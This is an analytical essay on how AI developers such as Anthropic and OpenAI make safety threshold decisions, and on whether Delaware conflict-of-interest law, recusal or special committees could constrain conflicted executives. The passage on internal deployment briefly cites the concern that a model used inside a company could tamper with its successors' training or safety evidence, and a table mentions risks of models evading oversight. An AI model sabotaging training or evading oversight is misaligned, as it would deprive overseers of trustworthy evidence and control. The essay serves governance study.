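# Recusal and special committees for conflicted executives in AI safety decisions

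## What a threshold decision is and who makes it now

Recusal and special committees are procedures for decisions in which the person who would normally decide has a personal stake. Recusal means that person steps aside, and a special committee is a group of a few company directors with no stake who decide instead. Recusal comes from the courts, where judges have long stepped aside from cases in which they have an interest. Corporate lawyers use both procedures for business deals, such as the sale of a company to its largest shareholder. Developers of advanced AI now face a different sort of decision several times a year. They have to decide whether a new model has become dangerous and, if so, whether they may still go on training it or sell access to it.

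For now, developers mostly make threshold decisions themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others each publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses severe risks and what it does at each level of capability. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. But a company's own executives, who often gain from approval, still make the first decision and, under most of the frameworks, the final one.

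### Three devices in corporate law

Suppose a restaurant chain needs a warehouse, and its chief executive, who holds 40 of the chain's 100 shares, has one to sell. She wants a high price for it, but as chief executive she ought to get the chain a low one.

Recusal means that she does not deliberate or vote on the purchase, or influence it in any other way. If she keeps briefing the employees who value the building, she has not recused herself, even if she stays out of the boardroom.

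A special committee is a group of disinterested directors to whom the board gives its power over this one matter. "Disinterested" means they have no material stake in the purchase and no material tie to her. The committee can bargain, look at other warehouses or refuse the deal.

In a majority-of-the-minority vote, the purchase needs most of the votes from shareholders who have no conflict. Her 40 shares do not count, so if all the other shareholders vote, at least 31 of their 60 shares must be in favour.

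The warehouse sale is an easy case because it has one asset, one price, and a seller everyone can identify. Decisions about AI models have none of these features, and they take several distinct forms.

### Five decisions

A threshold decision is a company's decision about whether a model has reached a dangerous capability, whether its safeguards are sufficient, or whether the company may train it further, use it internally or release it. Changes to the safety framework also count, because a new definition can determine the outcome before anyone tests a model.

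**Has the model reached the capability?** A capability threshold is a written description of something a model could do that would make severe harm more likely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met that description, the first of its models to do so.

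Test scores inform such a finding but do not determine it. OpenAI describes the last step as a holistic judgment on all the evidence. Anthropic's practice is similar. In September 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic held this judgment "with some uncertainty", according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model.

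The threshold for automated AI research has proved the hardest to apply. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, a model crosses it if it could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

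By November outsiders were publicly disputing the answer. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, which bears on the first route, but it was uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted Anthropic's findings on biology but objected to its decision that the model had not crossed the research threshold. He cited METR's estimate from a few days earlier that AI was already speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3.

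That figure does not decide the matter, because Anthropic compares the overall growth of capabilities with the fastest sustained growth it saw before AI contributed much. Since July the company has held that steady progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. The two sides therefore disagree partly about which quantity to measure, and Anthropic chooses it. On 19 November Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had activated part of its policy just ahead of its stock market listing.

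**Do the safeguards suffice?** Once a model has a dangerous capability, someone has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, staff list the ways the harm could occur, match each to a safeguard, and set out the evidence that the safeguard works and the risk that remains. The test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard with no numerical threshold.

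Stricter safeguards cost money and annoy customers. Anthropic chose a wide margin for the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, knowing that the filters would block some harmless work. OpenAI's new monitoring for Astra adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A company therefore benefits a good deal if whoever sets the threshold decides that somewhat weaker safeguards are enough.

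One threshold decision is whether training may continue, since some risks arise before any customer sees the model. For Critical capabilities, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Constantin reported that it was doing so in August 2026, with Astra near the threshold. The revision was therefore expected, but OpenAI was rewriting the rule just as it was about to apply.

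Anthropic has moved away from a fixed stopping rule. According to GovAI, the first version of its policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay only in certain situations, for example when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In other situations it may pause at its own discretion, so much depends on the views of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing down enough to steer it safely.

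**May the company use the model itself, or release it?** These are separate decisions, and the first is easy to overlook. A developer can use a model for its own code and research months before the public hears of it. Anthropic warns in its policy that a model widely used inside an AI company might be able to tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading developers, now treat internal use as a separate step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review before internal deployment, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, has separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external release. The distinction matters for a conflict-of-interest procedure because a release at least gives outsiders something to examine, whereas internal use may leave no public trace for weeks.

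One threshold decision is whether to change the framework itself. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Many of the edits are minor, but others moved a threshold or replaced a commitment with an aspiration. It makes sense to keep the framework flexible, because the tests go out of date quickly and nobody has written a satisfactory definition of automated research. But an executive who had stepped aside from a decision on one model could have the same influence by helping to redraft the definition that applies to it.

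### Anthropic: two people decide, with one exception

Anthropic's formal decision process centers on its Risk Report, a description of the dangers of its current models that it publishes every three to six months. Staff experts assess the risks and write a draft, which colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders check for gaps. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment.

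The matter ordinarily stays within management until the chief executive and the RSO have made their decision. They then promptly share the decision, the report and the internal comments with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The LTBT elects Anthropic directors, and its trustees hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) stated when it announced Ben Bernanke's appointment.

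The exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk. The company might conclude that AI systems like its own are exposing the world to a high level of risk, but still argue for proceeding because rivals' models already impose most of that risk and one more adds little. If this argument plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the Board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the chief executive and the RSO. The report must then also explain how Anthropic's models and protections compare with competitors', how far the comparison influenced the assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

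This is the closest thing in any of the frameworks to taking a decision away from an executive, and Anthropic put it in a sensible place. Every developer can make the marginal-risk argument at the same time by pointing to the others, so people with less at stake should also review it. But there are three gaps.

- Somebody has to decide that the argument plays a major role. The policy names no one for this, and the RSO's general duties include judgment calls on how to interpret the policy. In practice the switch may lie with the people whose authority it would limit.
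- The extra approval attaches to Risk Reports. For a model that comes out between two reports, Anthropic promises a published analysis of the risks if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, but no vote by the Board or the LTBT.
- Executives who also sit on the Board may vote there. The trigger is the type of argument, and it has nothing to do with whether anyone has a conflict.

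Anthropic's policy has a conflict-of-interest rule for outside reviewers but no equivalent for the chief executive or the RSO. The reviewing organisation, the individuals who do the review and everyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company either. It is fair to reply that insiders unavoidably have a stake and that this is why the company wants outside reviewers, but anyone who says so accepts that money and close ties can distort judgment on these questions.

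Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. A finding that no model has crossed the threshold therefore removes this duty. The trustees can close part of this gap. Since version 3.2, of April 2026, they may ask for an outside review at any time, and they approve the choice of reviewers.

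Anthropic's chief executive and RSO propose changes to the policy, and the Board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. The directors therefore have more say over the wording of a threshold than over whether a particular model has crossed it.

### OpenAI: advice, decision, possible reversal

A decision at OpenAI starts with the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a team of internal safety leaders. It reads the test results and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. If so, it reviews the safeguards and can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger protections.

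The group's findings are advice to "OpenAI Leadership", which makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's 2025 summary of the framework. An appendix to the framework defines that term as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership decides whether to deploy and whether to accept any remaining risk. It also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. OpenAI states that the SAG has no power to "filibuster", so Leadership can decide without the group's participation.

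OpenAI's advisers owe their seats to the chief executive they advise. Their advice may still be good, and a chief executive who overruled it would leave a record, because OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary, but the record is internal, and the group cannot delay a decision.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the SSC would become an independent board committee, and it now belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation says the committee has authority over safety practices "across all of OpenAI", including the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the Board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

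A power to reverse a decision differs from a duty to approve it. At OpenAI, the chief executive's decision stands if the directors do nothing, whereas Anthropic lacks the approval its own policy calls for if its directors and trustees do nothing in a marginal-risk case. Reversal also becomes much less useful over time, since customers may have used a model for weeks before a committee concludes that it should not have been released.

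OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter in substance than Anthropic's, but the usual decision-makers apply them without extra approval.

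A second document appeared on 28 May 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a compliance text, meant to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The two differ in a few ways that matter here:

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
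|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers for most risks |
| Internal use | Safeguards during development for Critical models | Covered in some cases, for risks of a model evading oversight |
| Final decision | Chief executive or designee | No decision-maker named; refers to the Preparedness Framework |
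| Board's part | SSC may review, Board may reverse | SSC and the board of OpenAI Ireland see material changes to the text; the Irish board oversees risk for EU purposes |

The newer text sets a much lower bar for what counts as severe and involves a second board, in Ireland. It adds little about who has authority to decide. OpenAI writes that a model with acceptable remaining risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use" but does not say who would approve it, and refers readers to the older appendix for details of governance.

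The staff who prepare the evidence also matter, because everyone above them relies on their work. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The other large developers

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which SpaceX took over in 2026, have described their chains of authority more briefly. The entries below come from their 2025 frameworks. These companies revise their frameworks often, so anyone designing a procedure for one of them should check the current version first.

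| Developer and framework | Who approves | Approval needed from outside management |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Internal governance bodies, which review a written argument that the model is safe enough | None |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | A leadership team, which can also ask for more tests or safeguards | None |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | None for single decisions; general board oversight |
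| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | "Risk owners" for each area of danger; no final decision-maker named | None |

At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive also controls most of the shareholders' votes, and so can replace directors who overrule his decision on a release.

### What a delay costs the person who decides

A chief executive who owns 2 percent of a company worth $500 billion (the figures are invented) loses $500 million on paper if news of a delay takes 5 percent off the share price. The effect is stronger when the company is raising money. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and, as its *Announcements* show, launched the roadshow for its stock market listing the next day. A finding that the models needed two more months of work would have come in the middle of the share sale. Rivals may also use a delay to catch up, which would hurt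 even an executive who owns no shares, because pay, influence and reputation in this industry go to whoever leads it. Some incentives favor caution. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that the company has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A disaster would also ruin the executive along with the company. But strangers would bear most of the harm from a wrongly approved release, while an unnecessary delay hurts the company and the person who ordered it.

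## Whether Delaware's conflict rules cover a safety decision

A chief executive who would lose $500 million from a delay has a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, but probably not under Delaware law if he would lose the money as a shareholder and the other shareholders would lose in proportion. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both incorporated in Delaware, so its law sets the duties of their directors and officers. Delaware rewrote its conflict rules in March 2025, and the new rules suit sales, loans and mergers but don't cover most threshold decisions.

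### How closely a court looks

Directors and officers owe their company two duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own.

Judges enforce these duties more strictly in some cases than in others. In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, Cook (2026) distinguishes the standard of conduct (what directors ought to do) from the standard of review (the test a judge applies afterwards). The opinion, from the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's court for company disputes, lists three standards of review.

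The most lenient standard is the business judgment rule, the courts' presumption that informed, disinterested directors acting in good faith decided properly. A shareholder who claims that such a decision was careless must show gross negligence, which in Delaware means something close to recklessness. Enhanced scrutiny, the middle standard, applies in a few recurring situations, such as the sale of control of a company, and the judge asks whether the directors pursued a reasonable aim by reasonable means. Under entire fairness, the strictest standard, the defendants must prove both a fair process and a fair price.

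The chief executive who wanted to sell her warehouse to the restaurant chain held 40 percent of its shares. A court would probably treat her as a controlling stockholder and, if the chain had used no protective procedure, apply the entire fairness standard. She would then have to justify the price and explain who proposed the deal and who bargained for the chain.

Suppose the board of an AI company releases a model that the company's own testers thought unready. If the directors were disinterested and had read the testers' report, the business judgment rule applies, and the judge will not ask whether the safeguards were good enough. Even if a plaintiff overcame that rule, entire fairness would be awkward to apply, because a release has no price and most of the people who bear its risks are not parties to any transaction.

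A single conflicted director does not usually lead a court to review a decision for entire fairness. A stockholder who sues normally has to show that most of the board had a conflict, that a controlling stockholder stood to gain, or that a conflicted insider misled or dominated the other directors.

### Section 144 since March 2025

Section 144 of the Delaware General Corporation Law covers insiders' deals with their company. For decades it provided only that a contract between a company and its director was not void merely because of the conflict. The legislature replaced most of it with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which became law on 25 March 2025. Many people saw the bill as an effort to win back companies that were thinking of leaving Delaware after recent court decisions, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026), a commentary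 by the law firm Cooley.

The new text in the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) consists mainly of safe harbors. If the company follows one of the listed procedures, a court cannot use the insiders' conflict as grounds for awarding damages or issuing orders against them.

| Subsection | What it covers | Procedure that earns protection |
|---|---|---|
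| 144(a) | Acts or transactions involving a director or officer, or another business in which one of them has a position or a financial interest | Approval by disinterested directors, or by a vote of disinterested shareholders |
| 144(b) | Deals with a controlling stockholder, or acts that give it a benefit the other shareholders do not share | Approval by a committee of disinterested directors, or by a vote of disinterested shareholders |
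| 144(c) | Going-private deals, in which a controlling stockholder typically buys out everyone else | Both the committee and the vote |

In all three cases the insiders can instead show that the deal was fair to the company and its shareholders. A company may therefore skip the procedures, but its insiders then risk having to prove fairness in court.

Section 144(a) sets fairly light conditions for directors' approval. Everyone on the board or committee must know the material facts, including any part the conflicted person played in starting, negotiating or approving the deal. A majority of the disinterested directors must then vote for the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal.

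Section 144(a) does not require recusal. Its protection holds even if the conflicted director attended the meeting, joined the discussion and voted, provided that enough disinterested directors also voted in favour. A procedure for AI safety decisions modelled on this section would not require a conflicted chief executive to leave the meeting.

For a deal with a controlling stockholder, the board must expressly give the committee power to negotiate the deal and to reject it. The statute also narrows the definition of a controlling stockholder to someone who holds most of the votes, has the right to choose most of the board, or holds at least a third of the votes together with managerial power that amounts to the same control. A founder with 30 percent of the votes no longer qualifies, even if the directors defer to him, unless he has a right to choose most of the board or acts with others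 as a control group.

#### Who counts as disinterested

A disinterested director is not a party to the act or transaction, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who has such an interest. For a director, a material relationship is a family, financial, professional, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity.

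A material interest is an actual or potential benefit, including avoiding a loss, "other than one which would devolve on the corporation or the stockholders generally". For a director, the benefit must again be likely to impair objectivity. For an officer who is not on the board, it need only be material to that officer.

Delaware law also presumes that a director of a listed company is disinterested in any act to which she is not a party, once the board has determined that she meets the stock exchange's independence rules. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to rebut this. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) says the presumption should apply broadly, and beyond section 144 itself. The presumption will matter to any AI developer that lists its shares, as Anthropic set out to do in November. The exchange rules test only whether a director is independent of the company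 and of any controlling stockholder, so a director with a fortune in data centres could pass even though she would gain from almost every decision to develop AI faster.

#### Rutledge v. Clearway

Shareholders soon challenged the statute. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, the Delaware Supreme Court had to decide whether the safe harbors unconstitutionally stripped the Court of Chancery of its power to do equity, and whether the legislature could extinguish claims that had already arisen (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*). The justices unanimously upheld the law on both points on 27 February 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments* (2026).

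The safe harbors therefore also protect older deals, except those already in litigation by 17 February 2025, as Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity* (2025) explains. Delaware amended its corporate law again in the summer of 2026, but Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists changes only to three other sections. *Rutledge* settles that the legislature may offer this protection, but not what sort of "act" the protection covers, which is the harder question for a model release.

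### Why shares do not count

Most AI executives' largest stake in a release is their shareholding, which SB 21's definition of material interest leaves out. This exclusion makes sense in ordinary business. A chief executive with shares in a restaurant chain wants the chain to pay less for warehouses, just as the other shareholders do, so her shares help align her interests with theirs. The Delaware Supreme Court drew the same line, in similar words, in *Aronson v. Lewis* in 1984, long before SB 21.

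Delaware's conflict rules work badly when a decision benefits shareholders at everyone else's expense. Suppose that a release would add $10 billion to a company's value and expose strangers to expected harm of $30 billion. An executive with 2 percent of the shares gains $200 million and bears almost none of the harm. His shares give him an incentive to approve a release that does more harm than good, but every shareholder has the same incentive, so he has no conflict under Delaware law.

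Perhaps the best argument a safety advocate could make for recusal is that a different rule should apply to a public benefit corporation (PBC), the form that both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company have taken. Section 365(a), in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires PBC directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. A director with a large holding has a personal reason to favour the shareholders.

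Under Section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not "alone" create a conflict in a balancing decision, unless it would also have created one at an ordinary company. That exception might cover, for example, a director with a special class of shares that paid out in a quick sale while ordinary shares got nothing, but it does not cover a chief executive who simply owns a great many ordinary shares.

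Section 365(b) also gives PBC directors their own safe harbor. They satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under the same subsection, directors owe no duty to the people whose interests they are supposed to balance, so someone harmed by a model cannot invoke the balancing duty.

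*Drakes Landing* shows how much the safe harbor protects. MPower, a PBC that lends to international students, needed cash quickly in early 2025. Two of its lenders offered $20 million on terms that would convert their existing loans into shares and raise their combined holding from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. The two directors one lender had placed on the board recused themselves from an early vote. A committee of three disinterested directors then hired its own lawyers and bankers, looked for other offers and approved the deal. Shareholders with more than half the stock had asked in writing for a vote but did not get one.

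Cook dismissed the lawsuit on 29 July 2026. The shareholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested, and they had alleged no facts showing that it was uninformed. On the last element, Cook applied the test for corporate waste, which is met only if the company gets practically nothing in return for what it gives up. A model that brings in revenue will never count as waste under that test, even if it harms the public.

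The opinion offers safety advocates a little more on the remaining word, "informed". The MPower shareholders complained only about the search for a better price, and Cook replied that price concerns just one of the three interests that PBC directors must balance. By the same reasoning, directors who studied revenue forecasts but no evidence of danger could be open to challenge. But a plaintiff would need to know what the directors read, and disinterested directors who did read the evidence could still approve the release.

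### Decisions that never reach the board

Sections 144(a)(1) and 365 both concern decisions by directors. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily make safety decisions, and at OpenAI the chief executive or his designee makes them. If the board never votes, there is no directors' approval to examine under either section.

The board could take over any of these decisions, because Delaware law places the company's management under the board's direction. But boards delegate nearly all operating decisions, and neither section 144 nor section 365 requires them to take back the decision to release a particular model or use it internally. Internal use may begin without any formal meeting.

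Officers still owe the duty of loyalty when they act alone. A Responsible Scaling Officer would plainly breach it by taking a payment from a customer to approve a model, but not by approving the model in good faith while holding shares in the company. Harder cases between these two depend on whether the officer has some private interest beyond the shares.

### The case for a wider reading

The text of section 144 somewhat supports the view that it covers more than deals. The old version referred to a "contract or transaction". In 2025 the legislature replaced "contract" with "act", and releasing a model is an act. Section 144(b) can cover an act even without a second party, if a controlling stockholder gets a benefit that other stockholders do not share. That wording might well cover a founder who controlled an AI company and separately owned a robotics firm waiting for the AI company's next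 model.

For directors and officers, the act must also be one "involving or between" the company and the insider, or a business in which the insider has a position or a stake. A general release to the public is not between the company and its chief executive. It might "involve" him if it triggers a payment to him, or "involve" a supplier he partly owns. A court could decide either way.

Even if section 144 covers a release, the company does not have to set up a committee, because the section protects insiders and its procedures are optional. If the section covers the release, the executive can use the safe harbor by getting disinterested directors to approve it. If it does not, he has no safe harbor but can still rely on the business judgment rule, unless the plaintiff shows a conflict in some other way.

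A court could instead apply enhanced scrutiny. Drawing on an earlier decision, Cook notes that this standard applies when the setting can subtly undermine the judgment of even independent directors and the directors are also intruding on shareholders' rights, such as the right to vote or sell their shares. A release during a race with competitors fits the first condition very well, but it does not intrude on shareholders' rights, so a judge would have to stretch the doctrine. Cook allows that a version of enhanced scrutiny adapted to PBCs may apply when control of the company changes hands, but reviewing a change of control is very different from reviewing an operating decision.

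The best arguments that the conflict rules apply rest on interests particular to the executive. Pay that depends on a launch date, or a stake in a supplier or customer, gives the executive something that other shareholders do not get. The duty of loyalty covers such interests whether or not section 144 applies. A company that wants to know its legal exposure should therefore look first at the executive's pay contract and outside investments, and last at the executive's shares in the company. Someone worried about distorted judgment would probably start with the shares.

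A company's purpose can also be a reason to count shareholders' common gains in the test. Leaving them out makes sense if directors may legitimately pursue them, but OpenAI's charter forbids its directors to do so on questions of safety.

### How OpenAI's charter changes the answer

The public benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains in the long run. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's legal form lets the board weigh this purpose against shareholders' financial interests. An Anthropic director may therefore count lost revenue as a reason against delaying a model, as long as she weighs the other interests too.

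On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest" besides the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This rule is one of the commitments that the attorneys general of California and Delaware required before consenting to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Under paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the for-profit company's charter must require its board "to consider only the Mission" on these issues. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same commitment.

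The memorandum ties the clause to section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate law, which puts the board in charge of the company except as the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. OpenAI used that exception to replace the usual balancing with a single consideration. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of advocates who opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, says the clause is in Article III of the charter of OpenAI Group PBC.

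In practice, the clause restricts a director's reasons for voting. An OpenAI director who votes for a release because a delay would spoil a share offering has broken the charter, even if she owns no shares. If she owns $100 million of shares but votes purely on the evidence of danger, she has complied.

A plaintiff could argue that her $100 million now counts as a conflict because it gives her a personal reason to do what the charter forbids. The argument has real force, but neither section 144 nor section 365(c) makes an exception for mission-only companies. It would probably be easier to argue that she acted in bad faith by knowingly pursuing a forbidden aim. The plaintiff would then have to prove her motive, which is difficult because directors seldom record that they voted for financial gain.

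The clause has other limits:

- OpenAI has not publicly described what it treats as a "safety and security" issue, as Not For Private Gain (2026) points out. If the company classed the timing of a release as a commercial matter, the clause might not apply to it.
- The text refers to the board and to the members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). It does not mention a chief executive who makes the decision as an officer.
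- Nobody has to step aside. OpenAI also promised "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, but has not disclosed their details.

The OpenAI Foundation, whose board supplies the SSC's members, has its own financial stake in the company. It holds a large block of shares and a warrant that entitles it to more if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee towards speed. The conflict is milder than a personal one because the Foundation would spend the money on its mission, but a committee member could sincerely believe that a faster release serves humanity by funding the Foundation.

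The memorandum also provides for a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. This goes further than OpenAI's 2025 framework, which lets the committee review and reverse decisions. The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a release needs the committee's consent in advance.

### Four people and one release

Imagine a listed Delaware PBC worth $500 billion, with nine directors and no mission-only clause. It can release a new model on 1 December or spend three more months on safeguards. Everyone expects a delay to lower the share price by 5 percent. The table applies the definition of material interest to each of four people who might take part in the decision. All the figures are invented.

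| Person | What an early release is worth to them | Do all shareholders share it? | Interested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive with 2 percent of the shares | Avoids a $500 million loss on a $10 billion holding | Yes, in proportion | Probably not |
| Chief executive with a launch bonus | $20 million if the model is out by 31 December, on a salary of $1 million | No | Almost certainly |
| Chief executive with a private stake in a chip supplier | $60 million, if new orders add 15 percent to a $400 million stake | No | Very probably |
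| Director who runs a large customer | Her company saves $150 million a year with the new model, so a three-month delay costs it $37.5 million | No | Depends on her ties |

**The shareholder.** The size of the holding would make no difference, even if he owned 20 percent of the shares and stood to lose $5 billion. A controlling stockholder also falls outside section 144(b) if he gains only in proportion to his shares. The case would be less clear if the shareholder planned to sell shares the week after the launch, because he would then care about the price on one particular day. Delaware judges have occasionally treated an urgent need for cash as a separate interest.

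The other shareholders do not get the $20 million bonus, and it is 20 times his salary, so one would reasonably expect it to affect his judgment. It is much less certain that the release "involves" him within the meaning of section 144(a), but the duty of loyalty applies either way. The board could remove the problem by rewriting the bonus so that it no longer depends on the release date.

**The chip supplier.** A contract to buy the supplier's chips clearly falls within section 144(a), because the chief executive has a financial interest in the supplier. The release is a separate act, and the supplier may have no formal part in it. If the release makes the chip order necessary, a careful board would treat the two together. Otherwise the chief executive could step aside from the purchase decision and still determine the size of the order by setting the release date.

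**The director who works for a customer.** Her employer's savings do not go to the developer's shareholders generally, so the exclusion for shared benefits does not apply. Whether she has a conflict depends on how closely her job ties her to a company with an interest in the outcome. If the customer's annual profit is $1 billion, the delay would cost it just under 4 percent of that, which might or might not sway her. The stock exchange presumption probably favours her, since exchanges judge business ties largely by the size of payments relative to revenue. A challenger would need specific facts, for example that her own pay depends on a product built on the new model.

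OpenAI has a parallel to the last case. In July 2026 it appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to the boards of both the Foundation and the for-profit company. Both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI's shares are not listed, so the exchange presumption would not help them. The customer relationship is a good reason to ask what their companies expect from each model, though it does not make the two directors interested in every release.

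Suppose the chief executive with the bonus brings the decision to the board. He has a strong defence if the other eight directors are disinterested, know about the bonus and approve the release in good faith. If he decides alone as an officer, he has no such vote to rely on. A launch bonus therefore gives him a legal reason to go to the board, but a $500 million exposure through shares does not.

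### What a company has to adopt for itself

Delaware law does not require recusal, a special committee or a majority-of-the-minority vote for a threshold decision. It offers protection to companies that use independent approval for conflicted deals, and it punishes disloyalty after the fact. A developer that wants any of the following for its safety decisions has to adopt it voluntarily, or accept it in an agreement with a regulator as OpenAI did:

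- a rule that sends the decision to the board or a committee before a model goes into use;
- a definition of "interested" that includes large shareholdings;
- recusal of anyone who meets that definition, from changes to the safety framework as well as from decisions on single models;
- a committee with power to refuse a release or stop training;
- a shareholder vote, if the company thinks one would be useful.

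The definition of a conflict needs the most care, because a company that copied section 144 word for word would exclude a chief executive with a $20 million bonus from a safety decision but let one with $10 billion in shares make it.

The strength of these rules also depends on where the company writes them down. A recusal rule in a published safety framework is a policy, which management may be able to change quickly. A rule in the charter is the most durable, since amending it normally takes a shareholder vote as well as board approval. Section 144 expressly preserves lawsuits seeking court orders over acts that violate a company's charter or bylaws, or an agreement with a governmental authority. The charter can also make the balancing duty stricter. Under section 365(c), a PBC director without a conflict who fails to balance the three interests has not acted in bad faith for the purposes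 of personal liability, "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides".

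## Deciding when an executive must step aside and what that means

Delaware law lets a company decide when an executive must step aside from a safety decision. The drafter of a recusal procedure therefore has to start with the trigger, the condition that requires recusal. An executive who does not meet that condition keeps all his usual authority, however well the company has written the rest of the procedure.

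### Three ways to write the trigger

Under the mildest design, an executive declares any conflict before a threshold decision, and the board decides case by case whether he should step aside. This can catch conflicts that no drafter would have listed, such as a spouse's negotiations for a job with a large customer, and it removes nobody without a reason. But it depends on the executive noticing the conflict and admitting it. His colleagues then have to tell their boss that they doubt his judgment, perhaps two days before a launch. Because they own shares too, they will probably treat his as harmless, as Delaware law does.

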